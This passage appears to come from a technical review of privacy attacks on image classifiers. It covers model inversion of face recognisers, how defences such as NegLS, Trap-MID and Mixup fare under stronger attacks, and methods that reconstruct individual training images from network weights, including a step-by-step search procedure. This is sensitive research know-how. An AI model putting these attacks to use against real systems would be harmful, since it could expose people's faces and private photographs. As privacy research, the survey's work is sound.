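Torp and colleagues didn't expect the regression to apply to defences that interfere with the attacker's gradients, so they left those out. Smith, Torp and Breuer added such defences in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, including NegLS, which trains the network to be overconfident, and Trap-MID, which plants artificial patterns to draw the search away from real faces. They also included adversarial training and Mixup, a common training technique that blends pairs of photographs and their labels.

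The pseudo-R² fell from 0.95 to 0.317 when the published coefficients were applied to 32 networks of these kinds. Adversarially trained networks leaked far less than expected from their robustness, and some defences seemed to protect privacy without reducing robustness.

One possible reason was that the standard attack had failed for reasons unrelated to privacy. Smith and colleagues adjusted the attack's objective and optimisation settings while keeping the same generator and target networks. They also scored the original reconstructions with a second Inception-v3, which they had trained adversarially. It classified 93.3% of real FaceScrub test photographs correctly, against 96.9% for the standard evaluator. The table shows attack accuracy for ResNet-152s trained on FaceScrub:

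| Training | Standard attack and evaluator | Best of three attacks, standard evaluator | Standard attack, robust evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 96.9% | 46.3% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 13.1% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% | 6.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 23.2% |
| Mixup | 48.8% | 90.6% | 33.1% |
| Adversarial, weaker | 67.6% | 84.2% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial, stronger | 43.0% | 63.2% | 90.1% |
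| Anti-adversarial | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.2% |

Taking the best of three attacks can only raise the score, but the increases are too large to be due to chance. With a better attack, Trap-MID leaked more than the undefended network had under the standard one. NegLS lost most of its apparent protection. The eyes, nose and mouth had been visible in its input gradients even when the standard attack failed, so information about the face was already available. Only anti-adversarial training kept its low score, which makes it less likely that the score merely reflected a weakness of the standard attack, though a different attack might still succeed.

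The choice of evaluator mattered just as much. With the images unchanged, switching to the robust evaluator raised attack accuracy from 0.430 to 0.901 for the more strongly adversarially trained network and lowered it from 0.823 to 0.463 for the undefended one. Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator as the correct one. They suggest that the robust evaluator may be better at recognising visible facial structure, but it also shares a training method with the networks that score higher under it, and Ho and colleagues' work shows how shared features can inflate a score. Only careful human ratings of the same images could settle this.

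One causal test even gives opposite results depending on the evaluator. If robust features cause leakage, adversarial training should increase it. Leakage does increase when measured with the robust evaluator, but it decreases when measured with the standard one, even with the better attacks. Mejia and colleagues, whom Torp and colleagues cite, had earlier found that adversarial training made low-resolution attacks succeed where they had previously failed.

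Smith and colleagues refitted the regression using 16 networks that were either undefended or trained with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI, so its new pseudo-R² values aren't directly comparable with the earlier 0.317. Replacing the standard attack and evaluator with the better attacks and the robust evaluator raised the refitted model's pseudo-R² on the 32 networks from 0.598 to 0.740. The root-mean-square error fell from 28 to 16 percentage points, which is still large for predicting how much a particular network leaks.

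The coefficients also changed a good deal. In the original regression, robustness to the smallest changes went with more leakage (a coefficient of 4.4), but in the refitted one it went with slightly less (−1.2, and the same with both changes to the measurement). Robustness therefore helps predict leakage beyond the original defences, but the published formula doesn't describe a fixed relationship between the two.

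Smith and colleagues suggest that robust networks leak more because more of their gradient lies in directions the generator can follow. This is the alignment that Peng and colleagues measured. Adversarially trained networks had much higher alignment scores (0.39 to 0.51, against 0.14 to 0.22 for undefended ones), but alignment alone predicted attack accuracy poorly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.085 on the 32 networks. For example, NegLS had a higher score than the undefended ResNet-152 on FaceScrub but a much lower attack accuracy under the standard attack.

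Robustness can also protect privacy when the attacker sees only the network's outputs. *Robust Privacy* proposes giving the same answer for every image in a neighbourhood of the one submitted, so that the attacker learns nothing by making small changes to the image. This is compatible with the other results because the method hides the signal in the outputs, while the attackers in those experiments have the weights.

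### False certainty as protection

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, explain how some defences make the search fail. A search that uses a generator starts from a random face, usually a stranger's. An ordinary network gives the stranger a low probability of being the target, and the probability rises as the face comes to resemble the target. If the network already gives the stranger a probability close to 1, the search has little left to improve, so the gradient shrinks and the search stops at the wrong face.

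False certainty here is the average highest class probability a model assigns to photographs of people outside its training set. It was 0.42 for an undefended ResNet-152, 0.60 with the BiDO defence, 0.90 with NegLS and 0.88 with MIDRE, which erases random patches of the training photographs. Among eight versions of each defence, trained with different settings but similar in test accuracy, those with more false certainty tended to have lower attack accuracy, with correlations between −0.91 and −0.96.

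Zhang and colleagues also changed the certainty directly by dividing every logit by a temperature T before the softmax. For two people with logits of 10 and 0, the first person's probability is 99.995% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 10. The division doesn't change the order of the classes, so test accuracy stays the same. Raising the temperature of a defended network from 4 to 35 reduced its false certainty from 0.90 to 0.37, and attack accuracy rose from 29% to 84%. Lowering the temperature of an undefended network raised its false certainty from 0.38 to 0.94 and reduced attack accuracy from 90% to 56%.

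Changing the temperature rescales the logits but leaves the weights untouched, so it is a more specific intervention than anti-adversarial training. The information that the attack recovered at the higher temperature must already have been in the defended network. Rescaling the logits also can't change which small alterations to an input flip its label, so true adversarial robustness stays the same while attack accuracy changes greatly. Robustness therefore can't fully explain the measured leakage.

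False certainty isn't the whole explanation either. TL-DMI resists the standard attack despite having little false certainty (0.48), and Trap-MID has less than the undefended network (0.35). BiDO+, a later version of BiDO that also trains on photographs of strangers, reduced BiDO's false certainty from 0.60 to 0.22, but attack accuracy rose only from 49.4% to 52.4%. Most of BiDO's protection must therefore come from something else. The correlation of −0.96 across BiDO's settings may arise because stronger settings increase false certainty and resistance separately.

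NegLS fits the false-certainty account well, since changing the attack objective recovered much of the leakage. TL-DMI fits the robustness account better, because it is extremely sensitive to small changes and even the best of the three attacks reached only 45.9%, less than half the figure for the undefended network.

Defending a network by making it falsely certain also makes face recognition worse at rejecting strangers. When an operator sets the confidence threshold to accept 95% of photographs of known people, an undefended network also accepts 19.4% of photographs of strangers. A network trained with NegLS accepts 97.6% of them, matching each to a known person.

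Zhang and colleagues recommend Mixup instead. It replaces two photographs x₁ and x₂ with the blend λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, blends their labels in the same proportion, and draws a new λ at random for each pair. On FaceScrub, this cut attack accuracy from 85.9% to 10.9%, while test accuracy fell from 96.4% to 94.6% and false certainty fell from 0.42 to 0.27. Softening the labels without blending the photographs gave no protection (attack accuracy was 86.3%), so blending the photographs matters.

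Mixup also seems to escape the trade-off with robustness. At a limit of 0.0005, robust accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 75.6%, whereas anti-adversarial training reduced it to zero. But Zhang and colleagues tested only standard attacks. In Smith and colleagues' experiments, a better-tuned attack raised attack accuracy on a Mixup network from 48.8% to 90.6%, about what the network's robustness would suggest. Their network used much milder blending, so the result may not apply to the stronger version. Until someone tests that version with better attacks, its low score could reflect either real privacy or a search that got stuck.

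### What a recognisable face proves

If people reliably recognise someone in a reconstruction, and the generator was trained without images of that person, then the network being inverted exposes that person's appearance. This is a loss of privacy even if no photograph leaks, because the shape of a face identifies someone in any picture. But as Torp and colleagues point out, the output is a likeness of the class and need not copy any one photograph.

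Protecting individual photographs may therefore still leave a person's likeness exposed. Differential privacy, for instance, usually limits the influence of each training example, but the likeness can come from features that dozens of examples share.

How much personal information a likeness reveals depends on what the classes are. In a face classifier each class is one person, so typical features of the class are personal information. Torp and colleagues also attacked networks trained to recognise 120 dog breeds, where a convincing picture of a typical beagle reveals nothing about any particular owner or photograph.

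The evidence on robustness comes almost entirely from face classifiers trained on two collections of celebrity photographs. The attackers had the classifiers' weights and a generator that produces high-quality images of faces. Hospital scans or factory images may have no comparable generator, in which case the attack may recover much less, even from a network that holds as much information about its training images. Torp and colleagues leave open whether a similar trade-off exists for language models and diffusion models.

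## Recovering individual training examples from the weights

When Torp and colleagues trained a face classifier on shuffled labels, model inversion failed, even though the network could fit the labels only by memorising each photograph. Recovering memorised photographs takes a different kind of search. Haim and colleagues look for a whole set of training examples that would have produced the network's weights, whereas activation maximisation looks for an input that the finished network scores highly.

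### Weights as a sum over training examples

Their method applies to a classifier with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a single output f(x, θ) whose sign gives the predicted class. For training example xᵢ with label yᵢ, let qᵢ = yᵢ f(xᵢ, θ). This is positive if the prediction is correct, and it grows with the network's confidence. The logistic loss on the example is log(1 + e^(−qᵢ)), so one step of gradient descent adds

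η Σᵢ sᵢ yᵢ ∇_θ f(xᵢ, θ), with sᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(qᵢ)),

to the weights. Here ∇_θ f is the parameter gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to every weight. Each example contributes its own parameter gradient, and the factor sᵢ is smaller for examples that the network already classifies confidently.

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c:

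f(x, cθ) = c^L f(x, θ).

Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks have this property if they have no residual connections and no biases (added constants) after the first layer. For a three-layer network, L is 3, so doubling the weights multiplies the output by 8.

Such a network can keep reducing its loss after it has classified every example correctly, because larger weights raise every qᵢ. This growth also changes how much each example contributes to the weight updates. Suppose two examples have q = 2 and q = 3. The first has a factor s of 0.119 and the second 0.047, a ratio of 2.5. If the weights of a three-layer network double, the values of q become 16 and 24, and the ratio becomes about 3,000. Late in training, almost everything added to the weights comes from the examples with the smallest q. These examples lie on the margin, meaning they are the closest to being misclassified.

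Lyu and Li, and then Ji and Telgarsky, turned this idea into a theorem. It assumes a homogeneous ReLU network, the logistic loss, and gradient flow, which is gradient descent on the full training set with infinitely small steps. If the network at some point classifies every training example correctly, its loss goes to zero, and the direction of its weights, θ/‖θ‖, converges to a KKT point of the problem

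minimise ½‖θ‖² over θ, subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ, θ) ≥ 1 for every i.

This is a maximum-margin problem, because finding the shortest weight vector that gives every example a q of at least 1 is equivalent to finding the largest margin for weights of a given length. Many weight directions classify the training set correctly, but by the theorem, training can converge to only some of them. Researchers call this preference for certain directions the implicit bias of gradient descent. A KKT point meets the conditions that an optimal solution must meet, but it may not be optimal.

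The conditions say that there are multipliers λᵢ such that

θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇_θ f(xᵢ, θ),

with every λᵢ ≥ 0, and λᵢ = 0 unless yᵢ f(xᵢ, θ) = 1. The weights are therefore a weighted sum of parameter gradients at the training examples on the margin. The random starting weights don't appear, because in the limit the learned part has grown without bound.

In a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σⱼ uⱼ ReLU(⟨wⱼ, x⟩), the equation for the first-layer weights of unit j is

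wⱼ = uⱼ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, summed over the margin images that switch unit j on.

Each unit thus stores a different mixture of training images. If unit 1 is on for images A and B and unit 2 only for A, then w₁/u₁ − w₂/u₂ is a multiple of image B. Comparing many hidden units in this way can recover individual images. A linear two-class classifier has only one such mixture, so its images can't be separated.

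### The search

Haim and colleagues turn the KKT conditions into a loss and search for inputs and multipliers that make it small:

minimise ‖θ − Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇_θ f(xᵢ, θ)‖² + 5 Σᵢ max(−λᵢ, 0) + R(x₁, …, x_m) over all xᵢ and λᵢ.

The first term measures how poorly the guessed examples account for the weights, and the second penalises negative multipliers. For images, R penalises only pixel values outside the allowed range. The loss leaves out the condition that margin examples have a q of exactly 1, because the trained weights have an unknown overall scale. In the first term, rescaling the multipliers can compensate for that scale.

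The search runs as follows:

1. Choose a number of candidates m that is at least twice the number of training examples, which the attacker needs to know only roughly. Label half of them +1 and half −1, so that there are enough of each whatever the true split.
2. Start each candidate as random noise, with a random multiplier between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the parameter gradient at every candidate and compare the weighted sum with the actual weights.
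4. Adjust all the candidates and multipliers to reduce the loss, and repeat.
5. Discard candidates with small multipliers, since they barely affect the sum, and remove near-duplicates.

Step 4 requires differentiating the parameter gradient, which contains the slope of each ReLU. That slope jumps from 0 to 1 and is constant everywhere else, so Haim and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve during the search.

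This search has one equation per weight, whereas a class score gives only one equation for a whole image. For the CIFAR-10 network described below, that is about 4.1 million equations for the 1.5 million pixel values in the 500 training images. A noisy image can get a high class score, but in this search a noisy candidate's parameter gradient would add noise to the first-layer weights computed from the candidates. This would increase the mismatch with the real weights unless they contain the same noise.

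### Twenty points and 500 images

The first test used 20 points on a circle, with alternating labels, and a three-layer network with 1,000 units per hidden layer. Starting from 100 random points, the search recovered all 20 training points with slight noise. Some of the 100 points ended elsewhere. Haim and colleagues removed most of these by dropping points with multipliers below 5, then merged points less than 0.03 apart. Maximising or minimising the network's output found only seven of the 20 training points, the ones at a peak or trough of the output.

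For images, they trained one network to separate odd from even MNIST digits and another to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, each on 500 images. Both had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The first-layer weights were initialised with a standard deviation of only 0.0001, and training ran for a million epochs (passes through the data), using all 500 images at every step. Test accuracy was 88.0% on MNIST and 77.6% on CIFAR-10.

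Haim and colleagues ran the search 100 times with different settings, at about half an hour per run on one GPU, and obtained 100,000 candidates for each network. Many were noise, so to find the good ones they averaged the candidates closest to each real training image and scored the result by SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. The 45 best matches from each network are slightly noisy but clearly show the original images, including pose and background. Maximising the output of the same networks gave only blurry or noisy class representatives.

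In *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023) later counted a match as good if its SSIM was above 0.4, the level at which they found images start to look alike. By that standard, they recovered 40 of the 500 CIFAR-10 images used to train a two-class network.

With 100,000 candidates, some matches could arise by chance. Haim and colleagues plotted each training image's best SSIM against the network's output for that image, and the good matches were images on the margin, as the theory predicts. Chance matches would not be expected to follow this pattern.

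Picking out the good candidates is harder for a real attacker, who has no training images to compare them with. Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2024) add in *Understanding Reconstruction Attacks with the Neural Tangent Kernel and Dataset Distillation* that tuning the search also relied on the training images, and that they couldn't reliably reproduce the results without careful tuning. Outside the top few, more than 70% of the reconstructions were poor. Haim and colleagues' experiments are therefore good evidence that the weights contain individual images, but weaker evidence that an outsider could extract them.

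Loo and colleagues also doubt that the networks had reached a KKT point. In the theorem, the weights grow without limit, but in their run the squared length of the weight vector grew only from about 333 to 377, which means that much of the final vector still came from the random initialisation.

The small first-layer initialisation may explain why the search worked anyway. With a standard deviation of 0.0001, the squares of the 3 million first-layer weights in the CIFAR-10 network add up to only about 0.03 at the start. The first-layer weights, which store the mixtures of images, therefore began with very little randomness, and nearly all of the initial randomness was in later layers. Haim and colleagues instead propose that small initial weights make training approach the KKT direction faster. With ordinary initialisation, they got poorer matches even from networks trained on only 10 or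 50 images.

Other departures from the theory affected the reconstructions less. Training for 10,000 epochs instead of a million gave reconstructions of similar quality, even though the MNIST network still misclassified some training images. The search also recovered images from a network trained on batches of 50 and from one with biases in every hidden layer. It did not yet work on convolutional networks.

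### More classes, other losses and weight decay

Buzaglo and colleagues extended the search to several classes by replacing the single output with the gap between the correct class and its strongest rival:

f_y(x, θ) − max_{j≠y} f_j(x, θ).

A more literal version of the KKT conditions, with a separate multiplier for every wrong class, failed to recover any images. The paper attributes the failure to the much larger number of unknowns.

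A ten-class network trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images gave 101 good reconstructions, compared with 40 from the two-class network. The proposed explanation is that more classes create more decision boundaries, so more training examples lie close to one. With the number of images per class held fixed, adding classes increased the number of recovered images even though the training set grew. However, the ten-class network had a test accuracy of only 32%, which is too low for most practical uses.

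Their second extension removes the need for the implicit-bias theorem. Suppose that training minimises a loss plus weight decay:

Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ, θ), yᵢ) + ½λ‖θ‖².

At a minimum the derivative with respect to θ is zero, which gives

θ = −(1/λ) Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ ∇_θ f(xᵢ, θ),

where ℓ′ᵢ is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the network's output. The weights are again a weighted sum of parameter gradients. This derivation needs no homogeneity, no particular loss and no infinite growth of the weights. It only needs training to come close to a point where the derivative is zero.

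For the squared loss ½(f − y)², ℓ′ᵢ is the error f(xᵢ, θ) − yᵢ. An example the network misses by 0.1 has ten times the coefficient of one it misses by 0.01. Consistent with this, Buzaglo and colleagues found that images with higher loss were easier to recover. The search worked for the squared loss and two similar regression losses.

Weight decay also made small initial weights unnecessary because it gradually removes the effect of the random initial weights, as in the linear classifier discussed earlier. With ordinary initialisation, Buzaglo and colleagues recovered essentially nothing without weight decay, but with some strengths of weight decay they recovered considerably more images than the small-initialisation method did. Weight decay also let them recover images from a small convolutional network with one convolutional layer of 32 filters followed by two fully connected layers.

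Finally, they varied the width of the hidden layers from 5 to 1,000 units and the size of the training set from 10 to 500 images. With 10 images, they recovered the whole training set from logistic-loss networks wider than 10 units and squared-loss networks wider than 50. With 500 images, they recovered at most 8% of the set, even from the wider networks. They still recovered some images, at lower quality, from a network with 10,000 units per layer trained on 5,000 images.

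### Using the starting weights

Loo and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows θ₀, the weights before training. This lets them subtract the random initialisation and work with the change in the weights, Δθ = θ − θ₀.

Their theory covers the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a network is so wide that its parameter gradients hardly change during training. The output is then almost linear in the weights:

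f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ⟨θ − θ₀, ∇_θ f(x, θ₀)⟩.

Every training step adds some combination of the same fixed vectors, one for each training example, so the total change is

Δθ = Σᵢ αᵢ ∇_θ f(xᵢ, θ₀).

For the squared loss, αᵢ is proportional to the error on example i, yᵢ − f(xᵢ, θ), summed over training. The attacker searches for examples and coefficients that reproduce Δθ. The equation holds after any number of steps, so training needn't converge. It also includes every example with a nonzero coefficient, rather than only those on the margin.

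Loo and colleagues prove that the search has recovered the entire training set if the network is infinitely wide, the examples all have length 1 and the mismatch is zero. They tested finite networks with two hidden layers of 256 to 4,096 units, biases and ordinary initialisation, on up to 500 images. At a width of 4,096, the best reconstructions looked the same as the originals apart from slight noise. Narrower networks had a fairly sharp limit on how many images could be reconstructed well. For 200 MNIST digits and a width of 1,024, quality collapsed after about 80 images.

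The errors were larger in networks whose parameter gradients had changed more during training. Loo and colleagues recovered more images when they kept the gradients fixed by training the linear approximation instead of the network. Stopping training early generally helped too, possibly because the gradients had less time to change.

Their search does better than that of Haim and colleagues only in some cases. In a comparison at similar width, it reconstructed the 50 easiest MNIST digits much better, but both did poorly on the rest. On CIFAR-10 it did worse at that width, though wider networks could reverse this. It used the same settings throughout, without tuning them against the training images.

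The number of candidate images also affects what is recovered. When Loo and colleagues searched for only 20 images in a network trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images, most of the results looked like class averages. An attacker who badly underestimates the size of the training set may therefore get summaries of the data instead of individual examples. Such summaries can still be very informative about the task. A new network trained on 20 reconstructed MNIST images had a test accuracy of 88.5%, compared with 73.5% for 20 random training images and 92.9% for all 500.

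Starting weights are usually secret when a developer trains a network from scratch, but public when the developer fine-tunes a published model. Loo and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on one photograph each of 200 bird species, and on similarly small samples of two other datasets. They recovered some of the training images, though the quality was limited.

Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, replace the infinite-width guarantee with a finite-width one for a simpler model, in which the first layer stays random and only the last layer is trained. If the network is wide enough and the search finds the exact minimum, it approximately recovers every training example with high probability. When both layers are trained, the change in the first-layer weights is made up of combinations of training images,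 so they use it to estimate the low-dimensional subspace that contains the data. Searching only this subspace gave better reconstructions on synthetic data and CIFAR-10 than searching over all pixels.

### Photographs behind a pretrained network

The images so far have mostly been 32 by 32 pixels or smaller. Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) worked with photographs of 224 by 224 pixels in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*. In transfer learning, a developer runs photographs through a large pretrained network, which turns each one into an embedding, and trains only a small classifier on the embeddings. Each input to the classifier is a list of 768 numbers instead of 150,528 pixel values, so there is far less to recover.

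They trained classifiers with one hidden layer of 500 units on 100 photographs of either food or wildlife, with weight decay. Most of the two-class classifiers had a test accuracy above 95%, so these were useful classifiers, unlike many in the earlier experiments. The attack has two stages:

1. Use the KKT search to recover embeddings from the small classifier.
2. For each recovered embedding, search for an image to which the pretrained network gives a similar embedding.

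The second stage is ordinary inversion and needs a prior. Oz and colleagues generate the image with an untrained convolutional network and adjust that network's weights, a method that favours natural-looking structure. This takes about 30 minutes per image, so they can't convert all 25,000 to 50,000 candidates from the first stage.

Oz and colleagues found a way to choose candidates without using the training set. Because good candidates tend to recur across runs, they grouped 25,000 candidates into 1,000 clusters, took the 45 largest, and converted only the average of each into an image. Many of these images resembled training photographs. A real attacker could do the same, so this addresses one of the main weaknesses of the original method.

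Many of the reconstructions clearly correspond to particular training photographs, but they are not pixel-accurate copies, and their quality depends on the pretrained network. The images were fairly close to the originals for DINO (a forerunner of DINOv3) and for a standard vision transformer. CLIP embeddings were hard to invert, so Oz and colleagues used a diffusion model to turn them into pictures. These pictures look natural but often match the training photograph only in general content, such as the same kind of food. Such matches are closer to model inversion than to data reconstruction.

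Oz and colleagues also inverted the true embeddings of the training photographs to separate the two sources of error. The reconstructions sometimes looked more like these inversions than like the photographs. In those cases the first stage had worked well, and most of the error came from turning the embedding back into an image.

### Training-like images

Suhail and Sethi (2024), in *Network Inversion for Training-Like Data Reconstruction*, took a different approach that works on larger training sets. They train a generator from scratch against the fixed classifier, without any photographs. The generator's loss rewards images that have properties the researchers expect of training examples:

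- The classifier assigns the intended label with high confidence.
- It still does so after a small change to the image.
- The derivative of the loss with respect to the classifier's weights is small.

Other terms encourage variety, smooth images and valid pixel values. The targets were convolutional classifiers trained with dropout, a technique that discourages memorisation. The training sets had 1,000 to 60,000 images for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and 1,000 to 10,000 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The reconstructed images resembled members of each class, and their quality fell as the training set grew. The later conference version, *Network Inversion for Extreme-Case Training-Like Data Reconstruction* (2026), covers more varied architectures and uses SSIM to measure similarity to the training images.

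These results are weaker evidence about individual examples than the KKT results, because none of the three properties is specific to training examples. The small-derivative condition, for instance, adds little to the first property because, as in the face attacks, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, whether or not the image was in the training set. The loss also does not require the images to account for the weights. It favours images that the network classifies very confidently, whereas the KKT search mostly recovers the examples that the network fits least confidently.

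A high SSIM score also doesn't show that the method has recovered individual training images. Many handwritten 1s look alike, so a typical 1 will be close to some training image even if the generator has learned only what the class looks like. A useful control would be to compare the generated images with both the training images and an equal number of real images not used to train the classifier. If they match the training images no better than the other real images, the method has found typical members of the class.

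### Which examples and networks are exposed

In all three derivations, an example is easier to recover if it has a large coefficient in the sum. In the maximum-margin theory, the examples with large coefficients are those on the margin. With weight decay they are the ones with high remaining loss, and in the neural tangent kernel regime they are the ones that the network was slow to fit. In each case, unusual examples are more likely to have large coefficients than typical ones. Oz and colleagues found a strong correlation between how close an example was to the decision boundary and how well they could recover its embedding.

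Deleting the exposed examples doesn't protect the rest. Loo and colleagues started with 900 CIFAR-10 images and repeatedly removed the 20 that were easiest to reconstruct, retraining a smaller network each time. Other images then became easy to reconstruct.

Recovery gets harder as the training set grows, because each additional example adds unknowns while the number of weights stays the same. Random cropping and flipping during training should make recovery harder for a similar reason, since the sum then runs over many altered copies of each photograph. Buzaglo and colleagues trained without such alterations and list this as a limitation of their experiments.

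Small batches break the assumption of gradient flow, but they may matter less. If the parameter gradients stay fixed, the order in which a network sees its examples changes only their coefficients, and the total is still a weighted sum of those gradients. The successful test with batches of 50 is consistent with this, though it covered only 500 images.

Recovery depends on training time because the random initial weights have to fade. Oz and colleagues used a step size of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.08 or 0.16, which shrinks the initial weights to 20–45% of their size after 1,000 steps and to 4–20% after 2,000. In their experiment with DINO embeddings of food photographs, the number of well-recovered examples began to rise after about 1,000 steps and levelled off at about 2,000, while test accuracy was still improving. Recovery therefore didn't require training the classifier for longer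 than usual. Without weight decay, the initial weights fade much more slowly, and recovery usually requires long training, small initial weights or knowledge of their values.

Residual connections break homogeneity. A block that computes x + wx gives x + 2wx when its weight doubles, which isn't a fixed multiple of the original output. The maximum-margin theorem therefore doesn't cover the FaceScrub ResNet-152. The weight-decay equation would still hold if training reached a minimum, but Buzaglo and colleagues tested only networks without residual connections. The fine-tuned ResNet-18 shows that recovery is still possible with residual connections when the attacker has the starting weights and the training set is tiny.

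*ImpMIA* (2025) says these attacks are limited to a few thousand training examples and mostly to simple fully connected networks. It instead uses the KKT equations for membership inference, testing which photographs from a given pool best account for the weights. This is easier because the attacker doesn't have to search over pixels.

Even for small networks, the theory doesn't fully explain why reconstruction works. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) notes that it is still unclear why minimising the KKT loss should lead to the true examples. The real training set satisfies the KKT equations, but *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) emphasises that other sets of inputs may satisfy them too.

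## When the weights determine the training data

### Counting equations and unknowns

Searching for the training data of a network with p weights means solving p equations, one per weight. If there are n training examples of d values each, the unknowns are the dn input values and one multiplier per example. Haim and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attack had more equations than unknowns, even though each search adjusted 1,000 candidates for only 500 training images. If there were fewer equations than unknowns, many sets of inputs would usually fit the weights equally well.

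Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, because some of them may be redundant. *Data Reconstruction* demonstrates this for networks with one hidden layer whose activation function raises its input to a fixed power α:

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ ⟨wⱼ, x⟩^α.

With α = 1 the network is linear, and its KKT equations depend on the training examples only through the sum Σᵢ λᵢyᵢxᵢ. This sum has d entries however wide the network is, so it can't determine several examples. With α = 2, the equations depend on the examples only through the matrix Σᵢ λᵢyᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ. For example, if λy = 1 for every example, the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives the identity matrix. The pair (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) gives the same matrix, so an attack based on these equations can't distinguish the two pairs.

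With α = 3, the equations involve sums of products of three entries, which do differ between the two pairs. The sum of the cubes of the first entries is 1 for the first pair and 0.6³ − 0.8³ = −0.296 for the second. *Data Reconstruction* proves that for α of 3 or more, the weights almost always determine every example on the margin, provided the examples have length 1 and are linearly independent, and the hidden layer is wide enough. For α = 3, the layer needs at least d(d + 1)/2 units, or about 4.7 million for CIFAR-10 images. The theorem doesn't show that the weights determine the examples in networks of ordinary size, and it doesn't cover ReLU.

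### The dn threshold

*A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (Iurada, Bombari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler rule based on the number of parameters, p. A model can fit its n training labels once p exceeds n, and an attacker can recover the whole training set once p is well above dn, where d is the dimension of each input.

Their theorem concerns a random features model, a network with one hidden layer in which training changes only the output weights:

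f(x, θ) = ⟨θ, φ(Vx)⟩.

Here V is a fixed random matrix, φ is the activation function, and φ(Vx) is the list of p features of the input x. If θ starts at zero and gradient descent minimises the squared loss, the final θ is a weighted sum of the feature lists of the n training examples, much as in the neural tangent kernel regime. It therefore lies in the subspace these lists span.

Suppose the attacker knows this subspace and finds n candidates whose features also span it. Iurada and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every candidate is close to some training example, provided p is well above dn. The theorem also assumes that all inputs have the same known length, that the examples are drawn independently from a distribution without heavy tails, and that n is at most proportional to d.

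The proof rules out blends of training examples. The features of a candidate x̂ must be a combination of the training features, φ(Vx̂) = Σᵢ aᵢφ(Vxᵢ). When p is large, the squares of the coefficients aᵢ must sum to about 1. If the non-linear part of φ is cubic, each aᵢ is roughly the cube of the cosine of the angle between x̂ and xᵢ. A candidate that equals a training example has a cosine of 1 with it, which gives the required sum. An equal blend of two perpendicular examples has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so both coefficients are about 0.35 and their squares sum to only 0.25. The error in these approximations shrinks roughly as √(dn/p), so p must be well above dn.

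Two gaps remain between the theorem and a working attack. Several candidates could match the same training example, and Iurada and colleagues rule this out only for n = 2. More importantly, a real attacker has θ, a single vector in the subspace, but not the subspace itself. The search therefore minimises the part of θ that lies outside the span of the candidates' features. Iurada and colleagues don't prove that reducing this part to zero always yields the training set, or that gradient descent can reliably reduce it that far.

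Iurada and colleagues tested the reconstruction on random features models fitted to 50 CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs and 50 of trucks, so n = 100, d = 3,072 and dn = 307,200. The training error reached zero at about p = 100, but the reconstruction error fell only when p was of the order of dn. At p = 10dn, or about 3.1 million, the reconstructions looked the same as the originals.

With ReLU, some images came out as photographic negatives, and the error measure counts these as matches. Adding a tanh term to the activation function removed the negatives.

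The attacker doesn't need to know n in advance, because they can add candidates until duplicates appear. From a model trained on 50 images, a search for 60 candidates returned all 50 images plus 10 duplicates, while searches for fewer than 50 returned mixtures of several images.

Iurada and colleagues also trained every layer of small networks, including fully connected, residual and transformer ones, on 5 to 100 images. To reconstruct the images, they used the final weights of all layers and the starting weights of the last layer. Reconstruction began to succeed once the number of weights in the last layer passed dn. These results suggest that the rule extends beyond random features, but the training sets were tiny, and the residual networks lacked the usual batch normalisation and pooling.

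ImageNet is far on the other side of the threshold. It has about 1.28 million training photographs, so at 224 by 224 pixels dn is about 190 billion. A ResNet-50 has 25.6 million weights, or one for every 7,500 pixel values. Iurada and colleagues suspect that recovering an entire training set is impossible when p is far below dn, because weights stored at a fixed precision hold too few bits.

This argument doesn't rule out recovering individual photographs. At 32 bits per weight, a ResNet-50 holds about 820 million bits, while one uncompressed photograph takes 1.2 million. By that count alone, the weights could store about 680 photographs. Networks tend to memorise unusual examples more than typical ones, and the theorem's assumption about heavy tails excludes very unusual data. Iurada and colleagues leave open whether such examples become recoverable before p reaches dn.

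### Guarantees for finite networks

The finite-width theorem from Tansley and colleagues fills one of the gaps, because it applies to the loss an attacker would actually minimise. It also concerns random features, but with biases and a bounded activation function such as tanh. Suppose any two training examples are at least Δ apart, and every example has a coefficient of at least c in the sum that makes up θ. If the network is wide enough and the search finds an exact minimum, then with high probability every training example has a candidate within Δ of it.

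The proof compares the network with an infinitely wide one. For each pair of inputs, the dot product of their features approaches a fixed limit as the width grows. Loo and colleagues showed that, in the infinite case, candidates that match the weights perfectly must be the training examples. Tansley and colleagues bound how far a finite network's dot products can be from the limit, and use this to bound how far the candidates can be from the training examples.

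"Wide enough" is very demanding here. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the required width is

d · (‖α‖₁ + ‖α̂‖₁)⁴ / c⁴,

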